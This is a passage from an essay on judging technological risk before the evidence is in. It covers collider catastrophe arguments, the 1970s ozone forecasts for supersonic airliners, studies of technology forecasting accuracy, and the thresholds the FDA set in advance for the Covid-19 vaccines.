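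Physicists closed this gap gradually. In 1999, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by a panel Brookhaven appointed, relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets do not exist. It also cited the survival of the Moon, whose surface contains iron and has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. The Moon argument required assumptions about how fast any strangelets would travel and whether colliding iron nuclei behave like colliding gold nuclei. A separate group at CERN considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in deep space. Any dangerous strangelets produced there could slow down and end up in newly forming stars, which would then explode far more often than astronomers observe. This argument avoids the assumption about speed, but it works only if strangelets last long enough to reach a star.

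For black holes, the 2008 report relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would not survive for nearly as long as astronomers know they do. By then RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which closely resemble iron nuclei, and the speeds of the particles supported the panel's assumption. The collisions behaved like a furnace at more than a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of forming a strangelet there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's results strengthened the case for starting the LHC, but they came too late to justify starting RHIC itself.

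In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument used to justify starting it. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the date at which the Earth formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

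### Kent's objection to the word "safe"

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the RHIC panel as saying that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet catastrophe and that the empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet. Kent objected to the reasoning that led physicists to call certain risk figures small enough. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and he accepted that the true risk might well be zero.

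The CERN group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But a risk of one in 50 million per decade, repeated for 50 million decades, makes a catastrophe more likely than not. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel included an upper limit of about one in 10,000, on less favourable assumptions, and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel tightened its figures and withdrew the reassurances. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never went back to the government with the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

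These figures are upper limits, so a figure of one in 50 million means that the risk is somewhere between zero and one in 50 million. In Kent's view, anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is exactly that high. That risk would correspond to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. Kent thought RHIC would clearly never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. When New Scientist put this kind of calculation to Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, he called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population.

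A very strict limit on the risk of catastrophe doesn't seem absurd. British radiation rules at the time capped the risk of killing about five people near a nuclear waste site at one in a million per year. If the limit must fall in proportion as the number of possible victims rises, the limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and lower still if future generations count. Anyone who rejects the proportional rule needs another, and the physicists had not offered one.

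Some people involved in the decisions at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that unavoidable dangers do not normally entitle anyone to impose avoidable ones on other people. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths on the grounds that many more people die of old age.

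Kent took more seriously the objection that he had counted the risks and ignored the benefits. Basic science has value, and a discovery at RHIC might one day save lives. A laboratory could have argued that the benefits justified a small risk, but that is different from telling the public there was no risk worth mentioning. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

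### When the argument itself may be wrong

Kent took the limits more or less at face value and asked whether they were low enough. Ord and colleagues asked whether anyone should take them at face value. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so X can happen in two ways:

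P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applied to each term, this gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that the report gives. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

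A smaller stated risk barely lowers the total risk if the argument for it might be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster at the LHC was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same invented chances that the argument is flawed and that a flaw would mean disaster, the total would still be one in a million.

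A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will fail only one time in a million, and the total drops to about two in a billion. The argument that any black holes made by the LHC would be harmless had roughly this structure. Theory predicts that such black holes evaporate at once. If they do not, they should remain electrically charged, so cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun without destroying either. If they somehow lose their charge as well, the survival of old white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that they are harmless. These arguments are not fully independent because they share much of their physics, so one cannot simply multiply their chances of failure.

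An argument that a catastrophe will not happen can be wrong in its model, its theory or its calculations. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. An incomplete theory led Lord Kelvin to badly underestimate the age of the Earth in the nineteenth century, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. Calculation errors are also common. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN group's paper on strangelets. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

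### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

Nobody knows the chance that a safety argument is flawed, or the chance of disaster if it is. The result depends heavily on both, as the table shows for a stated risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
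| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion |

Leaving the numbers out is also a guess, because someone who reads "one in a billion" as the actual risk has in effect assumed that the second term is negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, adds that decision-makers routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment. They have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

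One statistical study of biomedical papers provides some evidence about the first number. It estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may be more reliable than biomedicine.

The second number, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues work backwards from the risk society might accept. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to claim a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded in 2008 that the safety report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

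I would expect many physicists to answer that a mistake in a safety report does not create any black holes.

For microscopic black holes to cause a disaster, the collider would have to make them, and they would have to last, lose their charge and grow quickly. Physicists have separate reasons to doubt each of these steps, so a risk estimate well below 0.15% seems defensible. But nobody can say how far below, because some of those reasons rely on the same theories that might be flawed. The formula is much more useful for showing that a tiny stated risk is not the real risk than for estimating the real risk.

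Once a risk has been put at one in a billion, having someone else attack the argument may achieve much more than calculating the figure more precisely. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wanted someone to play devil's advocate and search for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to argue for the danger, which repeatedly criticize each other's work.

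### When "it might" deserves weight

This reasoning would still allow someone to drop a pencil, although some people worry that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even a dropped pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody can describe how dropping the pencil would do that, and holding on to it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

This is close to one of the two tests that Hansson proposed for nanotechnology, which is to check whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the technology. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, makes those tests the third step of a five-step procedure. The first step is to look for possibilities that point in different directions, so that the decision does not depend on whichever fear or hope someone happened to mention. In the second, scientists examine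 these possibilities and may refute some or make others more specific. The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it involves something new, has effects with no limit in space or time, or disturbs a complex system that is in balance. The last step is hypothetical retrospection.

Teller's question about whether an atomic explosion might ignite the air meets the tests for serious attention. The danger existed only if the bomb was built, the temperatures were new on Earth, and the damage would have had no limit. The possibility therefore deserved serious attention in 1942, even from people who shared Bethe's doubts. The physicists found it much less plausible at the second step, when they compared the energy gains and losses.

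Part of the cosmic ray argument is that the danger is not new. If the same kind of collision has been happening in nature for billions of years, the objection that it might cause a catastrophe has little force. The difference in speed did make the collider new in one respect, and physicists were right to give that difference particular attention.

A person can raise a possibility worth checking without being an expert. Before the United States exploded an atomic bomb under water in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a physicist who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, worried that it might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He deserved an answer, and physicists could give him one. In 1979, two of them calculated that the oceans would need about twenty times more than their actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons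 to ignite them.

The bare claim that something might go wrong therefore deserves most weight when the danger is specific to the action, the harm would be vast or irreversible, and nobody has yet investigated it properly. Its weight also depends on what we would lose by being cautious. The visitor to the arms factory loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Delaying a collider wastes money and postpones discoveries, but when the danger is to the whole Earth, those losses are small enough to justify a few months of independent checking.

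The weight given to a possible danger should fall as competent people look for it and fail to find it. Otherwise the delay could never end, which was the problem with Kass's moratorium on IVF. Some checks are possible only once the machine is running. CERN planned to use the LHC's first thousand or so collisions of heavy nuclei to test the furnace model that its strangelet argument relied on. This was a sensible way to catch a mistaken assumption early, but it could not have protected against a disaster during those collisions, so the case for switching on the machine still had to rest on the arguments made beforehand.

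## Supersonic airliners: forecasting harm before the fleet exists

In the early 1970s the United States government funded a large study of how a fleet of supersonic transports (SSTs), airliners that fly faster than sound, would affect the ozone layer. The fleet did not yet exist, but American planners expected manufacturers to sell at least 500 of the planes. Anyone deciding about the SST needed to know how much harm it would do, since losing 1% of the world's ozone would call for a very different decision than losing 20%, whereas physicists defending the colliders only had to argue that a catastrophe would not happen. The estimates changed greatly over the next ten years, and for a while the best models predicted that the planes would add ozone.

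### How jet exhaust destroys ozone

The heat inside a jet engine makes some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitric oxide (NO). In the stratosphere, nitric oxide destroys ozone in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second reaction regenerates the nitric oxide, which can then repeat the cycle, as chlorine from CFCs does. Chemists call NO and NO₂ together NOx.

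In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that natural NOx, at only about ten parts per billion, was already the main limit on stratospheric ozone. Measurements over the next decade supported him. The planned fleet would have burned about 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year at around 20 km, where air mixes so slowly with the air below that exhaust stays for roughly two years. Even on a low estimate of its emissions, the fleet would have added about as much NOx to the stratosphere each year as natural sources do.

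At lower altitudes NOx makes ozone rather than destroying it. It does this by reacting with methane in sunlight, much as car exhaust does in smog. A 1974 calculation put the height where the effect reverses at about 13 km. Ordinary airliners fly below that height and SSTs fly above it, but some of an SST's exhaust drifts down. A forecast of the ozone change in the whole column of air therefore has to subtract one large effect from another, and a modest error in either can change the answer completely.

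### Johnston's estimate of 1971

When government advisers met in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971, they were mainly worried about water vapour. A Boeing scientist had calculated that water from the exhaust would reduce ozone by 3.8%. Two other researchers, Park and London, added a discussion of nitrogen oxides (NOx) as an afterthought and estimated that these would reduce ozone by 1.8%.

Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, noticed that the calculation had one reaction running 10,000 times too fast. Johnston (1981) recalls in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* that he got an ozone loss of 49% when he repeated the calculation with the right value. He had also used a new laboratory measurement of a different reaction, and that measurement later proved quite wrong. At the meeting he proposed a motion that NOx was potentially important to stratospheric chemistry, but the panel voted it down.

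Nobody could then calculate how the exhaust would spread, so Johnston tried six guesses. He assumed it would spread evenly around the globe, in a layer between 1 and 16 km deep. The calculated ozone loss ranged from 3% to 23% depending on the depth, and he settled on 13%, give or take 10 percentage points. Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, add that he had used only about a third of the emissions General Electric's engineers quoted. Johnston calculated a loss of up to 50% under the main flight routes, where the exhaust might be ten times as concentrated.

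Johnston was honest about the uncertainties known by 1971, and his range covered them. It could not cover reactions that chemists had measured badly or left out, and those caused most of the later problems.

### Estimates that changed sign

Congress responded by ordering the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which the Department of Transportation ran until 1975. Its scientists measured NOx in the stratosphere from the ground, aircraft, balloons and satellites, often for the first time. The programme also funded new laboratory work and produced the first serious models of how the chemicals move and react. It concluded that NOx from SSTs would reduce ozone. One model it supported, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same emissions that Johnston had assumed and predicted an ozone loss of 12% worldwide and 25% in the worst-affected region. Time's *Pre Mortem on the SST*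 (1974) reported that the institute's work had confirmed the fears of 1971. The programme recommended redesigning the engines to cut their NOx by a factor of 60.

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California tracked how the forecast changed as understanding of the chemistry improved. They repeatedly recalculated the effect of the same hypothetical fleet, with emissions about a third higher than Johnston had assumed.

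| Date of the calculation | Effect of the same emissions on total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | A gain |
| 1981 | About 5% loss |
| 1988 | A loss of about the same size as at the end of the government programme |

The forecast changed from an ozone loss to a gain largely because one reaction was remeasured. In this reaction, nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from a short-lived fragment of water, and the new rate was about 30 times the old one. Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues (1978) explain in *An Assessment of the Effect of Supersonic Aircraft Operations* that the faster reaction produces more hydroxyl, another fragment of water. Hydroxyl turns NO₂ into nitric acid, which does not destroy ozone. The faster reaction also speeds up the smog reactions that make ozone. The government programme had predicted that 100 large SSTs would reduce ozone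 by 0.88%. Poppoff and colleagues calculated an increase of 0.03% to 0.12%, and noted that several recent studies were already obsolete.

They warned readers to treat their own figures with caution too, and a specific reason soon emerged. By 1979 the models were predicting far more nitric acid in the lower stratosphere than aircraft and balloons had found. The likely cause was too much hydroxyl in the models, which would also have made the planes look harmless. In 1980 several laboratories found that hydroxyl disappears faster than chemists had thought, and the models again predicted ozone loss. People could discover this mistake without a fleet of SSTs because the same model made a prediction about the existing atmosphere that they could check.

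Scientists could also partly test the forecast against past events. A burst of protons from the Sun in August 1972 created a lot of NOx high above the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a drop in ozone there that agreed fairly well with calculations. This was good evidence for the upper stratosphere, but the planes would have flown much lower. The atmospheric nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 had put NOx at about the planes' altitude. Livermore scientists calculated that the tests should have reduced ozone by 4% at most, but ozone varies so much naturally that a long Swiss record could neither confirm nor rule out a dip of that size.

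In 1981 Johnston expected a clear-cut answer within ten years. By 1990 he had some confidence in the models for planes flying below 12 km or above 21 km, but thought no model was good enough to determine where between 14 and 19 km planes might fly safely. For example, two equally plausible descriptions of how air mixes gave ozone losses of 0.01% and 0.7% for the same emissions between 15 and 18 km. He thought a useful answer would take perhaps another two to four years.

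### Why nobody built the American fleet

The House of Representatives voted to stop paying for the American prototypes on 18 March 1971, the day the Boulder meeting opened, and the Senate agreed six days later. According to Johnston and colleagues, the debate was mainly about economics, national priorities and sonic booms. Ozone came up late, and the calculation published by then concerned water vapour. Drafts of Johnston's paper on NOx circulated in the spring, but *Science* did not publish it until August, so his forecast can have played little part in the March votes.

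Britain and France built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but it failed commercially. Only 13 were flying in 1991, too few to have a global effect on ozone. So economics would probably have kept the fleet small whatever the chemists had found.

The forecast had more influence on the next generation of designs. In the late 1980s American manufacturers said they would not build an SST unless they could solve four problems, including ozone loss. Johnston and colleagues calculated that a commercially viable fleet with the engines of the day, cruising at about 20 km, would destroy around 15% of the world's ozone. NASA therefore set a target for new engines to emit at least 90% less NOx per kilogram of fuel than existing ones. Engineers could use that target even if the true loss was 5% or 25%.

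Johnston's 13% estimate can never be checked because the fleet never flew, so his warning has to be judged by the reasons he had in 1971. He distinguished between having scientific grounds to call for a study and having proof that the planes were safe or dangerous, and he claimed only to have grounds for a study. NOx seemed to control natural ozone, and the planes might roughly double the amount of NOx. That argument justified an investigation even though his percentage was shaky, and it would still have justified one if the planes had turned out to have no effect on ozone.

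### The newest estimates

Several companies want to bring back supersonic passenger flight. Van 't Hoff, Hauglustaine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assessment of the atmospheric and radiative effects of supersonic transport aircraft*, ran four atmospheric models on supersonic fleets that might be flying in 2050, each replacing about 4% of ordinary air traffic.

| Fleet | Average change in ozone | Range across the models | Added warming effect, milliwatts per square metre |
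|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 2, higher NOx | 0.3% loss | 0.1% to 0.4% loss | 19.1 |
| Mach 2, low NOx | 0.1% loss | Zero to 0.2% loss | 13.4 |
| Mach 1.6, low NOx, flying lower | Close to zero | Not stated as a percentage | 3.7 |

The Mach 2 fleets have 501 planes, almost exactly the number planned in 1971. The 40-fold difference from Johnston's estimate does not mean he was wrong by that much, because these planes cruise somewhat lower than 20 km and, even in the higher case, emit only about 60% as much NOx per kilogram of fuel as he assumed.

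The models now agree better than they used to, at least on the direction of the effect. In a 1999 comparison of seven models, the average ozone loss for one fleet was 0.17%, and the typical spread between models was larger than that. All four models in the new study show some loss for the Mach 2 fleet with higher NOx. This agreement is limited evidence because models can share the same mistaken reaction rate, as they did in 1978.

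Ozone may no longer be the main worry. Van 't Hoff and colleagues find that, leaving aside carbon dioxide and condensation trails, supersonic airliners warm the climate by up to 185% more per passenger-kilometre than ordinary ones. Most of this warming comes from water vapour, which lasts much longer in the stratosphere than lower down. A report for NASA attributes 54% of the ozone loss from a Mach 1.6 jet at 17 km to sulphur in the fuel and 35% to NOx. It finds that flying near 14 km would leave total ozone roughly unchanged, so an airline could avoid most of the ozone loss by choosing a slower plane that flies lower.

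### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both find old forecasts that support their views. Scoring every forecast in a set is a fairer test, and a few researchers have done this.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" before the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges had rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kahn and Wiener were therefore badly overconfident outside computing. Albright thought that computing forecasters had an advantage because computer components had been getting steadily better and cheaper for decades.

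In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those that work by physical force.

In 2013 Fye and colleagues scored technology forecasts on nine features and found that only two were significantly associated with accuracy in statistical tests. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether a development would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that they are always too optimistic.

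It is easy to read too much into these results. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. Judges could disagree, for instance, about whether a forecast that computers will transform education had come true. Even for precise forecasts, the facts needed to check them were sometimes hard to find. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so it is unclear whether "likely" meant a 60% chance or a 90% chance. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, and a hit rate of 80% is unimpressive if someone could have matched it by assuming that current trends would continue. Muehlhauser added that past forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate and may have used different methods from those people would use now.

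A more basic limit for a developer is that these studies mostly score forecasts of whether a technology will exist by a certain date, while Johnston was asking what a technology would do to the world if it did exist. A good record of predicting when faster computers will arrive is little evidence that anyone can foresee a side effect like ozone loss.

### Forecasting what people will do

The ozone forecast required chemists to work out what a given amount of exhaust would do, and someone else to estimate how many SSTs would be built and flown. The chemistry was difficult, but laboratories could improve it by measuring reactions again, while nobody could measure airlines' future demand for the planes.

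*Aircraft Emissions* (Oliver, Bauer and colleagues, 1977) reviewed the evidence for the US aviation authorities, using a projection of air traffic for 1990 that assumed rapid growth. The projection included 142 Concordes and Tupolevs, their Soviet equivalent. Although it was meant as a high estimate, this was about eleven times the 13 supersonic airliners in service around that date. An error that large in the number of planes would affect a forecast of harm more than most disagreements about the chemistry would.

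The size of a future fleet depends just as much on law and public opinion. The report for NASA found that a Mach 1.6 jet could attract up to 2.5% of the world's air travel in 2035, measured in seat-kilometres, but that restrictions on supersonic flight over land would cut this market by 80% to 100%. In June 2025 President Trump ordered US aviation authorities to repeal the ban on such flights. It is hard to see how anyone could have put a reliable probability on that order ten years earlier.

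There is much less evidence about forecasts of what society will do with a technology than about forecasts of the technology itself. No study seems to have scored a large set of old predictions about how people would use a new technology, and what would follow, as Fye and colleagues scored technical ones. The nearest substitute is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political and economic forecasts. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, mostly looking a few years ahead, and reported in 2005 that the experts did no better on average than simple rules such as extending recent trends.

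A later study by Tetlock and colleagues, published in 2023, is slightly more encouraging about long-range social forecasting. It scored forecasts of slow-changing events up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. However, forecasters of a new technology's social effects have no history to draw on like the decades available for nuclear proliferation.

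A developer therefore has reason to be more confident about how much each plane will emit than about how many planes airlines will buy, and should say which kind of claim its case depends on. It can also replace a social forecast, such as the size of the fleet, with a condition. A manufacturer or regulator can work out the effects of 100 planes and agree to reassess before the fleet exceeds that number.

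### Building for correction

David Horner, who applied Williams's Gauguin example to computing, thinks searching for accurate forecasts is a mistake. In *Nanoethics*, he gives three reasons why people cannot foresee the effects of a technology that spreads through society. They never have complete information. A prediction can change the events it describes, so a warning may prevent the harm and then look false. And technologies often produce the opposite of what their makers intended.

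Horner argues, following Collingridge, that people can never justify large decisions about new technology, because a justification would need knowledge of the future. Such decisions therefore can't be rational in the traditional sense, which requires that the people making them can justify them. Appealing to values doesn't help, he argues, since people disagree about values, change their minds, and can always ask what justifies the principle behind a value. He borrows a point from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that our duty is only to do what we think right in the situation as we believe it to be. Horner proposes a "fallibilist" approach, in which decision-makers assume that they may be wrong and keep testing their choices and values against new facts. A related paper, *Forecasting ethics and the ethics of forecasting*, adds that people can't have a duty to anticipate what is impossible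 to know.

Horner considers some good objections. Programmers before the year 2000 could predict very well what would happen to software that stored years as two digits, and they fixed much of it in time. Nor does being unable to know everything about the future mean that we know nothing about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends looking ahead within a "technological horizon", roughly the futures people can reliably picture by projecting from present technology and institutions. The effect of NOx on ozone was barely inside that horizon in 1971. Horner's claim that our ability to know the future of such technologies is practically zero goes well beyond the evidence, since the studies that scored whole sets of forecasts found many that were right.

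But a weaker version of his argument survives. Where forecasts swing as much as the ozone estimates did, it would be foolish to base a huge, permanent commitment on the latest one. A government that had approved 500 SSTs in 1978 because models predicted a slight gain in ozone would have seen that forecast reversed in 1980.

Nobody can choose a correctable design without forecasting what might need correcting. An aircraft maker that worried only about noise might make the engine nozzles easy to replace and never think about NOx. Judging whether a decision is reversible also requires predicting its effects. CFCs, for example, were much easier to stop making than to remove from the air.

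How long a harm would last is often easier to predict than how large it would be. In 1971 chemists could not say whether SSTs would destroy 3% of the ozone or 23%, but they had a fair idea how long the exhaust would stay in the stratosphere, because they had tracked radioactive debris from nuclear tests. If airlines grounded the planes, most of the extra NOx would be gone within several years, and someone could have known this without knowing how much ozone would be lost, or even whether any would be.

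Grounding the aircraft would have been difficult because the government expected the manufacturers to repay its money from the sales of 500 to 800 of them. Stopping production at 50 would have left everyone with a large loss and a strong motive to doubt the chemistry. Collingridge would have called that a high control cost. It was cheaper to agree on a NOx limit before anyone designed the engines.

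Correction also depends on noticing the harm. Concorde was a kind of trial, but 13 planes were too few to show how a larger fleet would affect ozone. Even if a larger fleet had destroyed several percent of the ozone, natural variation could have masked the loss for years, as it masked the effect of the nuclear tests. As the fleet grew, regulators would have had to rely on models to decide when to intervene, and for about three years those models would have indicated that the planes were doing no harm.

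## The mRNA vaccines: evidence thresholds set before the results

Researchers can largely limit a vaccine's effects to volunteers while they test it, which was impossible with supersonic airliners because any damage to the ozone layer would have affected everyone. In 2020, before anyone knew whether a Covid-19 vaccine would work, the American regulator announced what one would have to achieve. Pfizer and BioNTech, the first companies to meet that standard, had a better justification in advance than any of the developers in the earlier cases. Even so, their trial missed a heart condition that the vaccine causes in some young men.

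### Setting the bar

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The injected mRNA makes the body's cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for general use before, so the technology was experimental in van de Poel's sense.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its main threshold on 30 June 2020, four weeks before Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial. A vaccine had to be at least 50% effective, meaning it at least halved the number of cases compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. The second condition made it less likely that a vaccine would pass by luck. If a trial had 4 cases among vaccinated people and 8 among an equal number given the placebo, the estimated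 efficacy would be 50%, but with so few cases the result would also be consistent with a vaccine that makes people more likely to fall ill.

The companies wanted emergency authorisation, which is faster than a full licence. The law required only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective", benefits that outweighed the risks, and the lack of an adequate alternative. The FDA asked for much more in its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (October 2020), because millions of healthy people would take the vaccine. Researchers had to have followed at least half of the trial's participants for two months after their last dose, partly to catch delayed reactions and partly to check that protection outlasted the body's first, general immune response.

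The FDA also wanted to see about five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, to help it judge whether a vaccine could make the disease worse. In the 1960s, an experimental vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, had made some infants more seriously ill when they later caught the virus. Animals that received vaccines against earlier coronaviruses had sometimes developed similar lung damage. If a Covid-19 vaccine did the same, severe cases would accumulate among the vaccinated, but nobody could detect the pattern in a trial with hardly any severe cases.

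The two-month rule probably ruled out an authorisation before the American presidential election in November, as CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* pointed out. The guidance appeared amid reports that the White House had blocked a stricter version, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Two administration officials denied this in KUNC's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), saying that the guidance had simply gone through review. Either way, publishing the thresholds made it harder for a politician or a company to relax the requirements quietly. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that confidence in any vaccine authorised for emergency use would depend on how rigorous the criteria were.

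The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs promised to stop production if someone showed a danger, but they never said what evidence would be enough, so they could dispute every study as it appeared. Because the threshold for the vaccines was set before the results, Pfizer could hardly have argued in November that 40% efficacy was good enough.

The FDA labelled the thresholds as recommendations, however, and could have departed from them. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that naming an efficacy rate seemed to set a precedent. The agency later dropped the 50% figure and asked companies to justify their estimates instead.

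### Eight cases against 162

Pfizer and BioNTech injected 43,448 people, mostly in the United States. A computer assigned 21,720 of them to the vaccine and 21,728 to a saltwater placebo, and the staff who assessed their safety did not know who had received the vaccine. Everyone was due to get two injections three weeks apart. Among people with no sign of an earlier infection, the researchers counted confirmed cases of Covid-19 that began at least a week after the second injection. There were 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost the same size, so the efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, with an interval of 90.3% to 97.6%.

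The result far exceeded the FDA's two conditions. A split of about 56 to 114 among the 170 cases would have met both.

The trial also provided evidence on the danger the FDA had singled out. Ten people developed severe Covid-19 after their first injection, nine of them in the placebo group. If the vaccine had made no difference to severe illness, there would have been only about a 1% chance of a split at least this favourable. The researchers had agreed in advance to stop if severe cases were sufficiently more common in the vaccine group.

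On 10 December 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer COVID vax gets thumbs up from FDA's VRBPAC*). The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, which the advisers had received, listed unknown benefits and risks alongside the known ones. The agency authorised the vaccine the day after the vote.

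Some of those unknowns mattered greatly. Nobody had data beyond about two months, and *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) later reported that protection in the trial had fallen to about 84% after four months. The main result counted only people who fell ill, so it could not show how well the vaccine stopped people from infecting others.

### What 21,720 people could not show

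A simple calculation gives the limit on what such a trial can detect. Suppose a vaccine causes some harm in a proportion p of the people who take it. The chance that none of n vaccinated people suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. For n = 21,720, that is about 1 in 7,200. A trial of this size with no cases of a harm therefore gives 95% confidence that the harm affects fewer than 1 in 7,200 people. If a harm affected 1 in 7,200 people and 200 million took the vaccine, about 28,000 of them would suffer it.

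This bound covers only harms that appear during the follow-up, in people like those who joined. Pfizer's trial excluded anyone who had reacted severely to a vaccine before. On the first day of vaccination in Britain, two health workers with a history of serious allergies had severe allergic reactions. American health officials soon estimated the rate at about 11 per million first doses, which is far too rare for the trial to have detected reliably even without the exclusion.

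A harm that also happens without the vaccine is harder to detect. In the trial, 64 vaccinated people and 6 in the placebo group reported swollen lymph nodes, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. But four vaccinated people and nobody in the placebo group developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face. If the vaccine had nothing to do with those cases, there was a 1 in 16 chance that all four would be in the vaccine group. Four cases were too few to support a firmer conclusion, and the FDA asked for further monitoring.

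### Myocarditis

By April 2021 the Israeli health ministry was investigating reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men who had recently had a second dose. Israel had vaccinated most of its adults before any other country did, so it had enough vaccinated people for the pattern to show. American officials saw the same pattern in May and June.

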